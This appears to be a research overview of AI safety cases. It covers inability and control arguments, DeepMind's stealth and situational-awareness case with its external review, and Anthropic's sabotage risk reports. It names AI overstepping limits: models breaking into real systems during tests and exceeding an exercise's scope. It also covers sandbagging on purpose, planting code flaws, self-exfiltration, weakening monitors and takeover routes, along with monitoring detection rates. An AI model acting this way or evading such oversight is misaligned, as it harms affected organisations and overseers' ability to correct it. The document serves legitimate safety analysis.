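Running more copies of a model gives a system more attempts at a task. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, a single trial will probably fail, making it look as if the model can't do the task. But if 100 copies each try once, and their outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

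Clymer and colleagues think this model of the overall risk is too simple, because developers would react to a failed attempt. If they shut everything down the first time they catch an attempt, the system has to succeed before then. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of detection, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance of eventual success is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It could be higher in practice, since the system may learn about its developers' defences from attempts they miss. The 10% figure also depends on monitoring, so a developer who relies on it is making a control argument.

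Copies can also divide up the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question at the same time, single agents scored 0.349 on average and teams with a coordinator scored 0.631. If the threshold for having the capability had been an average score of 50% on these tasks, the teams with a coordinator would have reached it and the single agents would not.

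On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 0.568 on average, and the worst kind of team scored 0.170. The task had to be done in order, and a single agent could finish it in a few steps, but one team split it into separate jobs such as looking up a recipe and checking the inventory. Copies of an AI would probably help more with the parts of a takeover that can be split up, such as searching many programs for security flaws, than with a long plan in which each step depends on the one before.

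Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two agents that differed in their model, prompt or tools could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that the effort of coordinating could make larger teams perform worse, and that teamwork helped only if the underlying model was good enough. These results suggest that a developer can sometimes rely on a system's lack of a skill even if the system could make thousands of copies of itself.

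These findings are weaker evidence about a system that can get a lot of computing power. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that one agent matched or beat a team on questions that took several linked steps, when both used the same amount of reasoning. Their theory predicts that teams become competitive when they can use more reasoning. A system with stolen or rented computers could run teams even if they were inefficient. The strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old. However, Kim and colleagues found that teams added little or nothing where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so better models may gain less from working together on the same tasks.

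Testing thousands of copies together is impractical, so Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of a group's research changes as the group grows from 10 systems to 100 and then 1,000. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to predict such results from a small pilot, by estimating how many members of a team contribute independent evidence and whether adding more would still help. The method measures the variety and correctness of a team's answers, so it would not show whether the same agents could coordinate a covert operation.

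### Teams of different models

Suppose one model is autonomous but cannot hack, and another can hack but is not autonomous. On its own, neither can use a route that requires both capabilities, so each might pass its own inability assessment even though the two models together have both.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this result. A group of systems is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a "minimal unsafe set", which corresponds to a route's capability bundle with nothing unnecessary in it. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical idea is not new and that computer security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades. In records of AI agents using software tools for ordinary tasks, 42.6% of the sequences involved a step that required two or more capabilities at once. This figure doesn't measure how common dangerous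 combinations are.

When the bound is applied to a group of AI systems, its probabilities must cover every system that might take part. If each of ten different models has a 2% chance of being capable of stealth, the chance that at least one of them is could be as high as 20%. For ten copies of one model, the chance stays at 2%, because they all have the capability or they all lack it. A developer can test its own models, but it may know very little about other companies' models.

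Spera's method assumes that a group can make full use of anything one of its members can do. Kim and colleagues' planning results show that real teams may fall well short of this. But it also treats each capability as either present or absent, so the method misses groups whose members each have part of a skill and can combine the parts.

Some experimental evidence suggests that combining models can get around the safeguards on each one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that people could produce harmful material more often by dividing the work between two models than by using either one alone. Tomašev and colleagues consider a more distant possibility, that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents and initially go unrecognised. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, as well as testing each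 agent separately.

### Limiting what the system is given

Stix and colleagues argue that developers and governments should limit affordances now, because they can do so without first settling which combinations of capabilities are dangerous. They recommend asking whether a system needs each affordance for its task, and then restricting how the system may use it. For example, a system that has to read posts on a social media site may not need permission to publish them. The risk also depends on the setting. A system that transcribes old military documents poses a different risk from one that helps select targets, even if the armed forces use both.

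The blocking-set calculation can include affordances. In the worked example, suppose the later, more autonomous version needs internet access to complete the route through autonomy and cyber skill. The developer has cut off its access but estimates a 20% chance that it will get some anyway. Internet access can then replace cyber skill in the blocking set, which lowers the bound from 0.72 to 0.32, or from 0.77 to 0.37 with u. The 20% has to include the chance that the system persuades somebody to connect it. The developer's argument for this route is then a control argument rather than an inability argument.

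Restrictions also make a system less useful. Stix and colleagues expect that more capable systems will get wider access because of economic and strategic pressure. They warn that these systems might also persuade people to grant them access, or get around the limits themselves. They therefore expect restrictions to work mainly in the near term.

### Leaving a margin

One way to address the problem of combined capabilities is to set each threshold low enough to leave a margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing systems on easier versions of dangerous tasks to show how far the systems are from being able to do the actual tasks. In the example with hacking and persuasion, a threshold of 0.7 for each skill would be enough, because two scores below 0.7 cannot add up to 1.4.

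The lower threshold also catches harmless models. A model that scores 0.75 on hacking and 0.2 on persuasion cannot use the route, but it would now trigger new safeguards or a new safety argument. If every pair of scores were equally likely, lowering both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.7 would catch an additional 15% of all models, made up of 2% that are dangerous and 13% that are harmless. The problem grows with the number of skills that can stand in for one another. If a route required four skills to add up to 1.4, each threshold would have to be 0.35.

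Lower thresholds also mean that an inability case stops applying sooner, often before the system is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a case that rests on a system not crossing any of several capability thresholds, and predicts that systems will eventually cross them if progress continues.

A developer could avoid some false alarms by testing combinations of capabilities directly, with tasks that require several at once. It would then have to decide which combinations to test. Six capabilities make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and each result could change with the model's tools, its helpers and the number of copies of it.

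## Are the claimed prerequisites really necessary?

An inability case fails if the system doesn't need the capability it lacks, however good the tests are. The fullest public examination of a claimed prerequisite concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in 2025. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm because it lacked at least one of two abilities it would need. Outside reviewers replied in April 2026 that a model might cause severe harm without either ability.

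### DeepMind's argument

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which DeepMind first released in May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue that a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. They use tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

*Stealth* is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. "Top human-level" means at the 95th percentile of human ability. *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment to achieve a goal. DeepMind divides it into knowing facts about language models and how developers train and oversee them, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking new information about the current deployment. DeepMind does not define how much of this counts as "basic".

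DeepMind supports the stealth requirement by comparing AI with staff. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to evade it as well as those few people do. It relies on expert consensus for the situational awareness requirement. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats both requirements for a later model and links them to three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions.

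Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a model has the required stealth and a 10% chance that it has the required awareness. If every route to severe harm requires both, the chance that any route is open is at most 2%. If some routes require only stealth and others only awareness, the model must lack both for every route to be closed, so the chance that one is open could be up to 12%. If some route requires neither, the tests put no limit on that chance.

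### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports what six people found while working roughly a day a week for three months. They followed Assurance 2.0, which co-author Robin Bloomfield helped develop. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. Some of the six had never worked on safety cases before. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to favour evidence that supports it. Their findings are therefore more a list of faults than a balanced verdict.

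They first had to define "severe harm", since DeepMind had left that to society. They chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

The reviewers also noticed that DeepMind's headline claim was broader than its argument. DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text concerned severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional and to reflect DeepMind's assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

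The two versions of the claim need different arguments. DeepMind defines scheming as both knowing and covert, so harm through scheming requires some awareness and some stealth by definition, and the only open question is how much. The headline claim is not true by definition, because a model might do severe harm without hiding anything.

### What the cited evidence supports

DeepMind cites two works for its claim of expert consensus on situational awareness. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report describes a model that learns to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers agree that this supports a need for *some* awareness in deliberate scheming, but the report does not set a minimum. The other work, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also discusses failures that need no awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend,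 and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model carries the wrong goal from training into new situations. DeepMind cites three more papers on how much awareness a model would need, but they do not establish that "basic" is the right level either.

The stealth requirement is less well supported. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees. The comparison works only if ordinary oversight really has prevented severe harm by insiders, if companies will watch AI at least as closely as they watch people, and if AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind gives reasons to doubt the last two. A model may act faster than its overseers can respond, have many more opportunities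 than a person, or write code that nobody else understands. Companies may also save money by watching it less.

Two of the reviewers' objections dispute that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. A model with only stealth might find everything it needs to know in its instructions, and one with only situational awareness might talk staff into relaxing their oversight, or do harm openly with their approval. The reviewers therefore want developers to show that a model lacks both abilities, which in the example above means accepting the 12% bound.

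### Two accidents

The reviewers present two accidents as counterexamples to the stealth requirement. In both, somebody had access to a critical system and the ordinary checks failed, without any skilled concealment. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

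Only the CrowdStrike outage is severe by the reviewers' definition, since Knight Capital lost less than half of their $1 billion minimum. But one counterexample is enough to refute DeepMind's premise as written, which is that people in that position cannot cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. CrowdStrike's staff did, and a model that made the same mistake would do the same damage without any stealth.

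The accidents are weaker evidence about scheming. A scheming model would have to want the outage and get its update past the same checks. It might not need much stealth, because it could make the sabotage look like an ordinary mistake and would not need to hide once the computers had crashed. However, we hear about the faulty update that got through and not about the ones that somebody caught. The outage shows that such an update can get through, but a model could not count on it.

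The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid enormous unauthorised bets. This is closer to what DeepMind fears, since the trader acted deliberately and covered his tracks. The case would count against the stealth requirement if his concealment fell well short of the best people can do. The reviewers say it did, but they do not examine the case in detail.

### Does takeover require more stealth than an accident?

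A takeover has to last, so an AI system attempting one would have to keep succeeding while anyone who found out tried to stop it. In the CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, customers knew at once that something was wrong, and people could start repairing it.

A system that escapes notice 95% of the time when it does something it shouldn't will probably get away with a single act. If it needs fifty such acts, and its chances on each are independent, it has about an 8% chance of getting through all of them unnoticed (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). A level of stealth that is good enough for one act of sabotage can therefore be far too low for a long campaign. This makes the accidents weak evidence that a system could take over without stealth, and most routes to takeover require concealment.

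A system that removed its oversight early, by disabling its monitors or copying its weights to a computer outside the company, might need much less stealth afterwards. A single change that passes review, as CrowdStrike's did, could then be the hardest step in a takeover.

DeepMind's comparison with employees could not support the claim that takeover requires stealth. Even if companies usually catch saboteurs, that is little evidence of how well a government would notice an AI system gaining influence over its ministers. A safety case about takeover would need a separate argument for that requirement on each route, stating whom the system must hide from, for how long, and what those people could do if they found out.

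### Routes to severe harm that the reviewers found

DeepMind started from three kinds of sabotage. The reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm and then asked which abilities each required. The table gives their answers for a model used inside Google or DeepMind.

| Route to severe harm | Situational awareness | Stealth | How plausible the reviewers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits the gaps | probably necessary | helpful | low to moderate, but rising |
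| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand the systems they are meant to control | not necessary | not necessary | high without robust oversight |
| A misaligned model attacks directly | needed, but less than DeepMind assumes | needed, but less than DeepMind assumes | from low for helping to make bioweapons to medium–high for disabling safeguards |
| An employee gives a model too much access or too little supervision | helpful | helpful | moderate without extra safeguards |

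On the first route, a model that helps to write DeepMind's safety tools might change a program that scans code for flaws so that it skips certain files, or slightly lower the pass mark in a safety test. Months later, a more capable model is tested with the weakened checks. The reviewers think the first model could do this without much stealth because AI writes more code than people can reliably monitor. But each change still has to look innocent to anyone who reviews it. The reviewers have a good argument for lowering the stealth threshold, but not for removing the requirement.

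They argue that, in direct attacks, a model's surroundings can supply abilities it lacks. They diagrammed a deployed AI system with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and noted that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. A model could learn from instructions and stored notes where it is and who is watching. Software that lets it take many steps in a row could help it build a harmful sequence from actions that look harmless individually. A model that fails DeepMind's tests on its own might therefore have enough of both abilities once deployed.

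The other two routes involve no scheming. In one of the reviewers' examples, a coding agent changes the settings on a Google cloud service, a tired or trusting colleague approves the change, and payment companies, airlines and hospitals lose service. The agent only needs to be able to write and modify code. This example counts against DeepMind's headline claim, but falls outside an argument limited to scheming. The outage would not be a takeover, although the slow loss of understanding on the second route resembles the early stages of a gradual transfer of power.

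### How far the tests support the claim of inability

Even if both requirements were sound, DeepMind would still have to show that the model fails to meet one of them. Two reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported this by asking whether the results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They used five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than numbers, which would have been too subjective.

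They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. For situational awareness, their ratings were also moderate for the behaviour the tests measure and weak for the ability itself. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether a model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. A model could fail all nine because it gives up easily or uses tools badly.

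The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, rather than arguments that severe harm will happen.

The first counter-case, about relying on test results, covers the difficulty of proving that an ability is absent, including the chance that the model held back. The reviewers add that makers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. They don't say whether the figure is per hour, per year or per use. By that standard, no inability case that rests only on behavioural tests could succeed, whatever prerequisites it named.

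Their second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind never says who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or who can shut the model down. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, stop paying attention to frequent alerts and cut corners when they are busy. If AI helps to write the monitoring software, the AI can tamper with the oversight that is supposed to make stealth necessary.

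The third objection is that testing the product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. A developer can update a model after testing it, or give in to commercial pressure to watch it less closely. This would apply to nearly any developer's safety case, and the reviewers themselves say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

### What the case was for

DeepMind made much of this criticism possible by publishing the structure of its argument, releasing the tests for others to use and naming many of the weaknesses itself, including 10 of the 20 defeaters the reviewers later listed. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. But they objected that DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, even though it had left its own defeaters unanswered and had neither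 estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. The document that DeepMind published about Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety cites it, which suggests that it played a part in the decision to deploy. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of September 2025, describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". Two months later Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and said that it attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk to these tests. (Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since given the two abilities a formal level of their own.)

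The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the lack of items such as a hazard log or a target for acceptable risk matters less. The problems with the stealth requirement remain, because a research paper also needs evidence for its premises.

### Using the case somewhere else

In August 2026 some of the same people tried to put DeepMind's safety case to practical use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories, and which wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Companies in other industries can often build on a supplier's safety case for a component they buy, so the team tried to do the same with DeepMind's.

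DeepMind's claim did not transfer well to RobotCorp, because it was about use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and RobotCorp would be buying only the model. The acceptable level of harm was also very different. RobotCorp counts any death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable, while the external reviewers had put severe harm at $1 billion. RobotCorp also wants the chance of unacceptable harm from scheming to be below one in 40,000 over three months, and weak confirmation from tests cannot support a probability that low.

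Barrett and colleagues kept the inability argument for the time being as one of three branches, but concluded that there was "a strong case for removing" it. Eleven of the 18 defeaters they list target that branch. They were also uncomfortable relying on an argument that they described as flawed elsewhere in the same safety case. And they were surprised that DeepMind had named two necessary abilities without first listing the ways harm could happen, as safety engineers normally do, and showing that each one required those abilities.

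The branches Barrett and colleagues prefer do not depend on the model lacking any capability. One relies on physical limits on the robots that software cannot override. The other is a code-checking system that has to work against an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. DeepMind had assumed that oversight would work as well on AI as on people, but had not said how well it works on people. Barrett and colleagues replaced this assumption with a detection rate that RobotCorp could measure by planting harmful code changes and counting how many its checks catch.

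The exercise does not show that these controls would work. RobotCorp is imaginary, nobody has gathered the evidence for its controls, and the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for development. The exercise also does not independently confirm the April review, since Stephen Barrett led both projects and Bloomfield worked on both.

Its most useful observation is that DeepMind's case was arguably a control case all along, because the stealth requirement depends on oversight. A model has to be stealthy only if somebody is watching it, and extremely stealthy only if they are watching well. The situational awareness half of DeepMind's argument is closer to true inability, because a model that does not realise anyone is overseeing it cannot scheme against them, however good or bad the oversight is.

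Barrett and colleagues would still welcome an inability case with no assumptions about oversight, because a customer could rely on it wherever the model was used. They doubt such a case will remain possible for the most capable models. They cite a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which they say an OpenAI agent displayed stealth and situational awareness.

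## How do developers assess risk pathway by pathway?

Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to list the ways harm could happen before deciding which abilities a model would need. Anthropic does start with a list. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers eight pathways by which Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, could sabotage an organisation that uses it. For each pathway, Anthropic judges how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult that would be, then explains why it thinks the model won't succeed.

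Anthropic had practised this kind of assessment on older models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 and put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

### The eight pathways

In plain words, the model could:

1. do safety research slightly badly on purpose, over and over (diffuse sandbagging);
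2. tamper with a few important experiments or safety systems;
3. plant security flaws in code for later models to exploit;
4. corrupt the training data of later models so that they pursue harmful goals;
5. copy its own weights, or another model's, to an outside server and operate from there (self-exfiltration);
6. run on Anthropic's own computers for a long time without the usual safeguards (a persistent rogue internal deployment);
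7. sabotage research at other large AI developers;
8. sway major government decisions by shaping the information that reaches officials.

These are all intermediate outcomes that make a later catastrophe more likely, but none is itself a takeover or directly kills anyone. Anthropic is mainly concerned with very large increases, such as a rise of 50% or more in the probability of a global catastrophe. If that probability were 10%, sabotage on this scale would raise it to at least 15%.

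Anthropic has much less to predict because its assessment stops at the intermediate outcome. A later model that found a planted security flaw might use it to escape, to tamper with research or for something nobody has thought of. Anthropic doesn't have to work out which if it can show that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to plant the flaw. But a list of ways to commit sabotage leaves out routes to takeover that don't require sabotage, such as the gradual transfer of power. Anthropic makes only a limited claim about pathways it has not listed.

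### How Anthropic rates a pathway

*Frequency* is how often the model would have to take misaligned actions for the pathway to lead to catastrophe. *Complexity* is how difficult the hardest of those actions would be. Anthropic then grades each mitigating factor as weak, moderate or strong. Two factors appear on every pathway. One is lack of *propensity*, meaning that the model does not seem inclined to take such actions, and the other is monitoring and related safeguards.

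The table gives Anthropic's ratings for three of the eight pathways.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other moderate or strong factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | high | low | strong | weak | none |
| Self-exfiltration | low | high | moderate | moderate | high odds of detection; limited stakes |
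| Persistent rogue internal deployment | moderate | high | moderate | weak | none |

Diffuse sandbagging takes so little skill that no inability argument can rule it out. The model only has to do worse than it could, without doing so badly that somebody investigates. Anthropic instead relies on its finding that Opus 4.6 lacks the kind of goal that would make it sandbag often. People also still took part in all the critical research, so Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. Quadrupling the time would still be a serious delay, and Anthropic grades the protection from human involvement as weak and expects it to get weaker as AI does more of the research.

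The case for ruling out a persistent rogue deployment is the weakest of the three. Anthropic grades monitoring as weak, partly because even one successful launch could have serious consequences. It also gives a weak grade to the argument that many employees might notice missing computing power because it is so valuable.

Lack of propensity is the only factor that Anthropic grades as strong on any of the eight pathways, and it does so on three. By Anthropic's own grades, the case therefore depends more on what the model is inclined to do than on what it cannot do. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a trustworthiness argument than to an inability argument.

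The grades are also hard to add up. Anthropic has no rule for how many weak and moderate factors make up for the lack of a strong one, or for combining the pathways. The factors can fail together. If Anthropic had missed a harmful goal in the model, its argument from lack of propensity would be weaker on all eight pathways.

### Why long plans are easier to rule out than single actions

A pathway is easier to defend against when it requires a difficult plan, because an unreliable model will probably make a visible mistake somewhere in it. The same is true when a pathway requires the model to misbehave in many unrelated situations. A model that does so must have a fairly consistent goal, which testing would probably have revealed.

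Monitors are also more likely to catch a model that misbehaves often. Anthropic had an automated monitor that checked at least 10% of the prompts that most of its staff sent to Claude Code, its coding tool. If a monitor checked a random 10% of the model's actions and detected any sabotage among them, it would have a 10% chance of catching a single act, but a 96% chance of catching at least one of thirty (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). A few clear detections might be enough for Anthropic to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

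Defenders get neither advantage when a pathway requires only a single simple act. Anthropic accepts that the fewer and simpler the acts a pathway requires, the more the case has to depend on safeguards specific to that pathway. It rates none of the eight pathways low on both frequency and complexity, although it describes the requirements for sabotage at other developers only as "varied".

Single acts matter most if the misalignment is *context-dependent*, meaning the model has a harmful goal only in certain situations. Anthropic admits that its case against this kind of misalignment is weaker, because the result depends on which situations it tests. It argues that such a model would struggle to carry out a long plan, because other copies would not share the goal and the model would have to spread it through messages and code that people or monitors can read. This is a good argument against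 a conspiracy among hundreds of copies, but it has little bearing on one copy that does something harmful once.

Much of the monitoring also happens after the event, so it can only limit damage that takes time to become irreversible. Anthropic thinks most pathways to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible.

### A closer look at self-exfiltration

To get a copy of its weights out of Anthropic, Opus 4.6 would have to take a small number of highly suspicious actions, plan carefully, and know the company's systems. To keep running unnoticed, it would have to do sustained work on tasks that Anthropic thought were near or beyond its limits.

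The inability argument here is that an escape should soon end if the model cannot support itself. Anthropic grades Opus 4.6's weak ability to fund and sustain itself as only a *weak* mitigating factor, and expects it to limit the model only "somewhat", even though it sees a substantial chance that an escaped Opus 4.6 would run out of money or break down.

A failed escape could still do harm, which is one reason for caution. The outside server might be less secure than Anthropic's, making it easier for criminals to steal the weights. The criminals, or a sympathetic person, could then pay for the computing power themselves.

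The factors that Anthropic grades as moderate have more to do with detection. Anthropic expects that a model planning something this complicated would reveal the plan in its written reasoning. It also expects that the model would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded, which makes monitoring more effective. Even so, Anthropic says only that it would more likely than not detect a failed attempt.

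Anthropic also argues that the stakes are limited, since an escaped Opus 4.6 would probably have difficulty causing catastrophic or irreversible harm. It suggests that the value of the warning from a failed attempt might outweigh the damage from a successful one. This argument about stakes is the closest Anthropic comes to a Harm Inability argument on this pathway. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects it for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses internally, and sees no reason to presume that its escape would not be "quite bad".

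### How inability supports the other arguments

Anthropic's case against sabotage by Opus 4.6 depends on four claims:

- Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
- Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how the model behaves, found no sign of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
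- The model is limited in how well it can reason without writing its reasoning down and in how well it can carry out complex long-term plans, which makes ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

Two of these are claims about inability. The claim that the model cannot hide its goals supports a trustworthiness argument, because it is meant to make the alignment assessment believable. The claim about reasoning and planning supports a control argument, because it is meant to show that fairly modest monitoring is enough. Neither means that the model could not cause a catastrophe if nobody were watching. Anthropic says that it lists a capability limit as a mitigating factor only where the limit directly stops the model from following a pathway, and that such limits more often help indirectly.

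DeepMind, by contrast, used Gemini 2.5 Pro's limited stealth to argue directly that the model could not do severe harm.

Opus 4.6's ordinary mistakes are part of the evidence that it could not fool the assessment. It got dates wrong, ignored tools it had been given and accidentally deleted files, often in the kind of coding work for which Anthropic had trained it most intensively. Anthropic reasons that a model this unreliable would probably have accidentally revealed an attempt to deceive the assessment during so many tests. The company calls this evidence indirect, and it will disappear as models become more reliable.

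Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on models that it deliberately made misaligned, and the methods caught most of the bad behaviour. But those models were weaker than Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks its biggest difficulty is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. It tried to make the tests more realistic by basing some of them on its employees' real work, and it looked at how the model behaved in actual use.

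Anthropic meant these arguments only for models much like Opus 4.6, and it lists developments that would call them into doubt, such as a significant improvement in reasoning.

### How the August report divides the risk

By August 2026 Anthropic had to assess two stronger models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as "heavily used" by Anthropic staff. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) keeps essentially the same eight pathways but organises the argument around kinds of misalignment.

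Anthropic now defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations, after allowing for safeguards. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model, and if it could affect what the model does. The total has three parts:

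Risk = risk through the listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The risk from unlisted pathways plays the same role as *u* in the blocking-set calculation. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system causes on purpose, for example by planting harmful examples in the training data.

Anthropic divides the risk through the listed pathways again, according to whether it already has reason to think that the misalignment exists and how widely it appears. *Pervasive* misalignment shows up across such a broad range of situations that training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment may appear too rarely for that. For each kind, the risk is a product:

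P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | has occurred, but expected harm is low | likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | expected harm is low, with less confidence | likely |

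This division makes it easier to see what each part of the case depends on. Anthropic can't argue that known misalignment is improbable, because it has already seen some, so it has to argue that the harm would be small and that safeguards would work. For pervasive misalignment, the case depends almost entirely on the claim that there is none. Thezvi disputes even the table's "somewhat likely", arguing that if Anthropic had failed to detect pervasive misalignment, it probably would not have stopped the harm either.

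Thezvi also calls these equations accounting identities, which are true by definition but hard to use because nobody can measure the quantities in them. Anthropic rates most of these quantities in words, so it uses the equations to organise its judgements rather than to calculate a number.

### The claim about covert capabilities

Most of the August case depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. These are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate it and limit the harm it does. In tests, the models were poor at concealing their reasoning and actions.

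The claim matters because most of Anthropic's other evidence comes from looking for problems and not finding them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes the alignment assessment. If the assessment would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. If the model is so good at hiding that the assessment would catch it only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to only about 9%. How reassuring a pass is therefore depends on how well the model can hide misalignment.

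Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims depend on this one, and it lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. But the evidence for this claim also comes from tests, and a model might deliberately underperform on them.

### Why the rating went from "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The rating for Mythos 5 was still "very low" on 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had mistakenly said "low". The summary was in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests and behaviour. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

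Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts.

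The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic rated in February without knowing about the incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. Nobody was checking those transcripts for real break-ins, so the models did not need covert capabilities to go unnoticed for so long. Thezvi raises this as an objection to Anthropic's assumption that it would notice if its models were behaving badly.

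Another incident came too late for Anthropic to analyse in the August report. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic still thought that its individual claims pointed to a "very low" risk through the listed pathways, but chose "low" because it was less sure of them. Thezvi agrees with the higher rating but notes that it was unavoidable, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the overall risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

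### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

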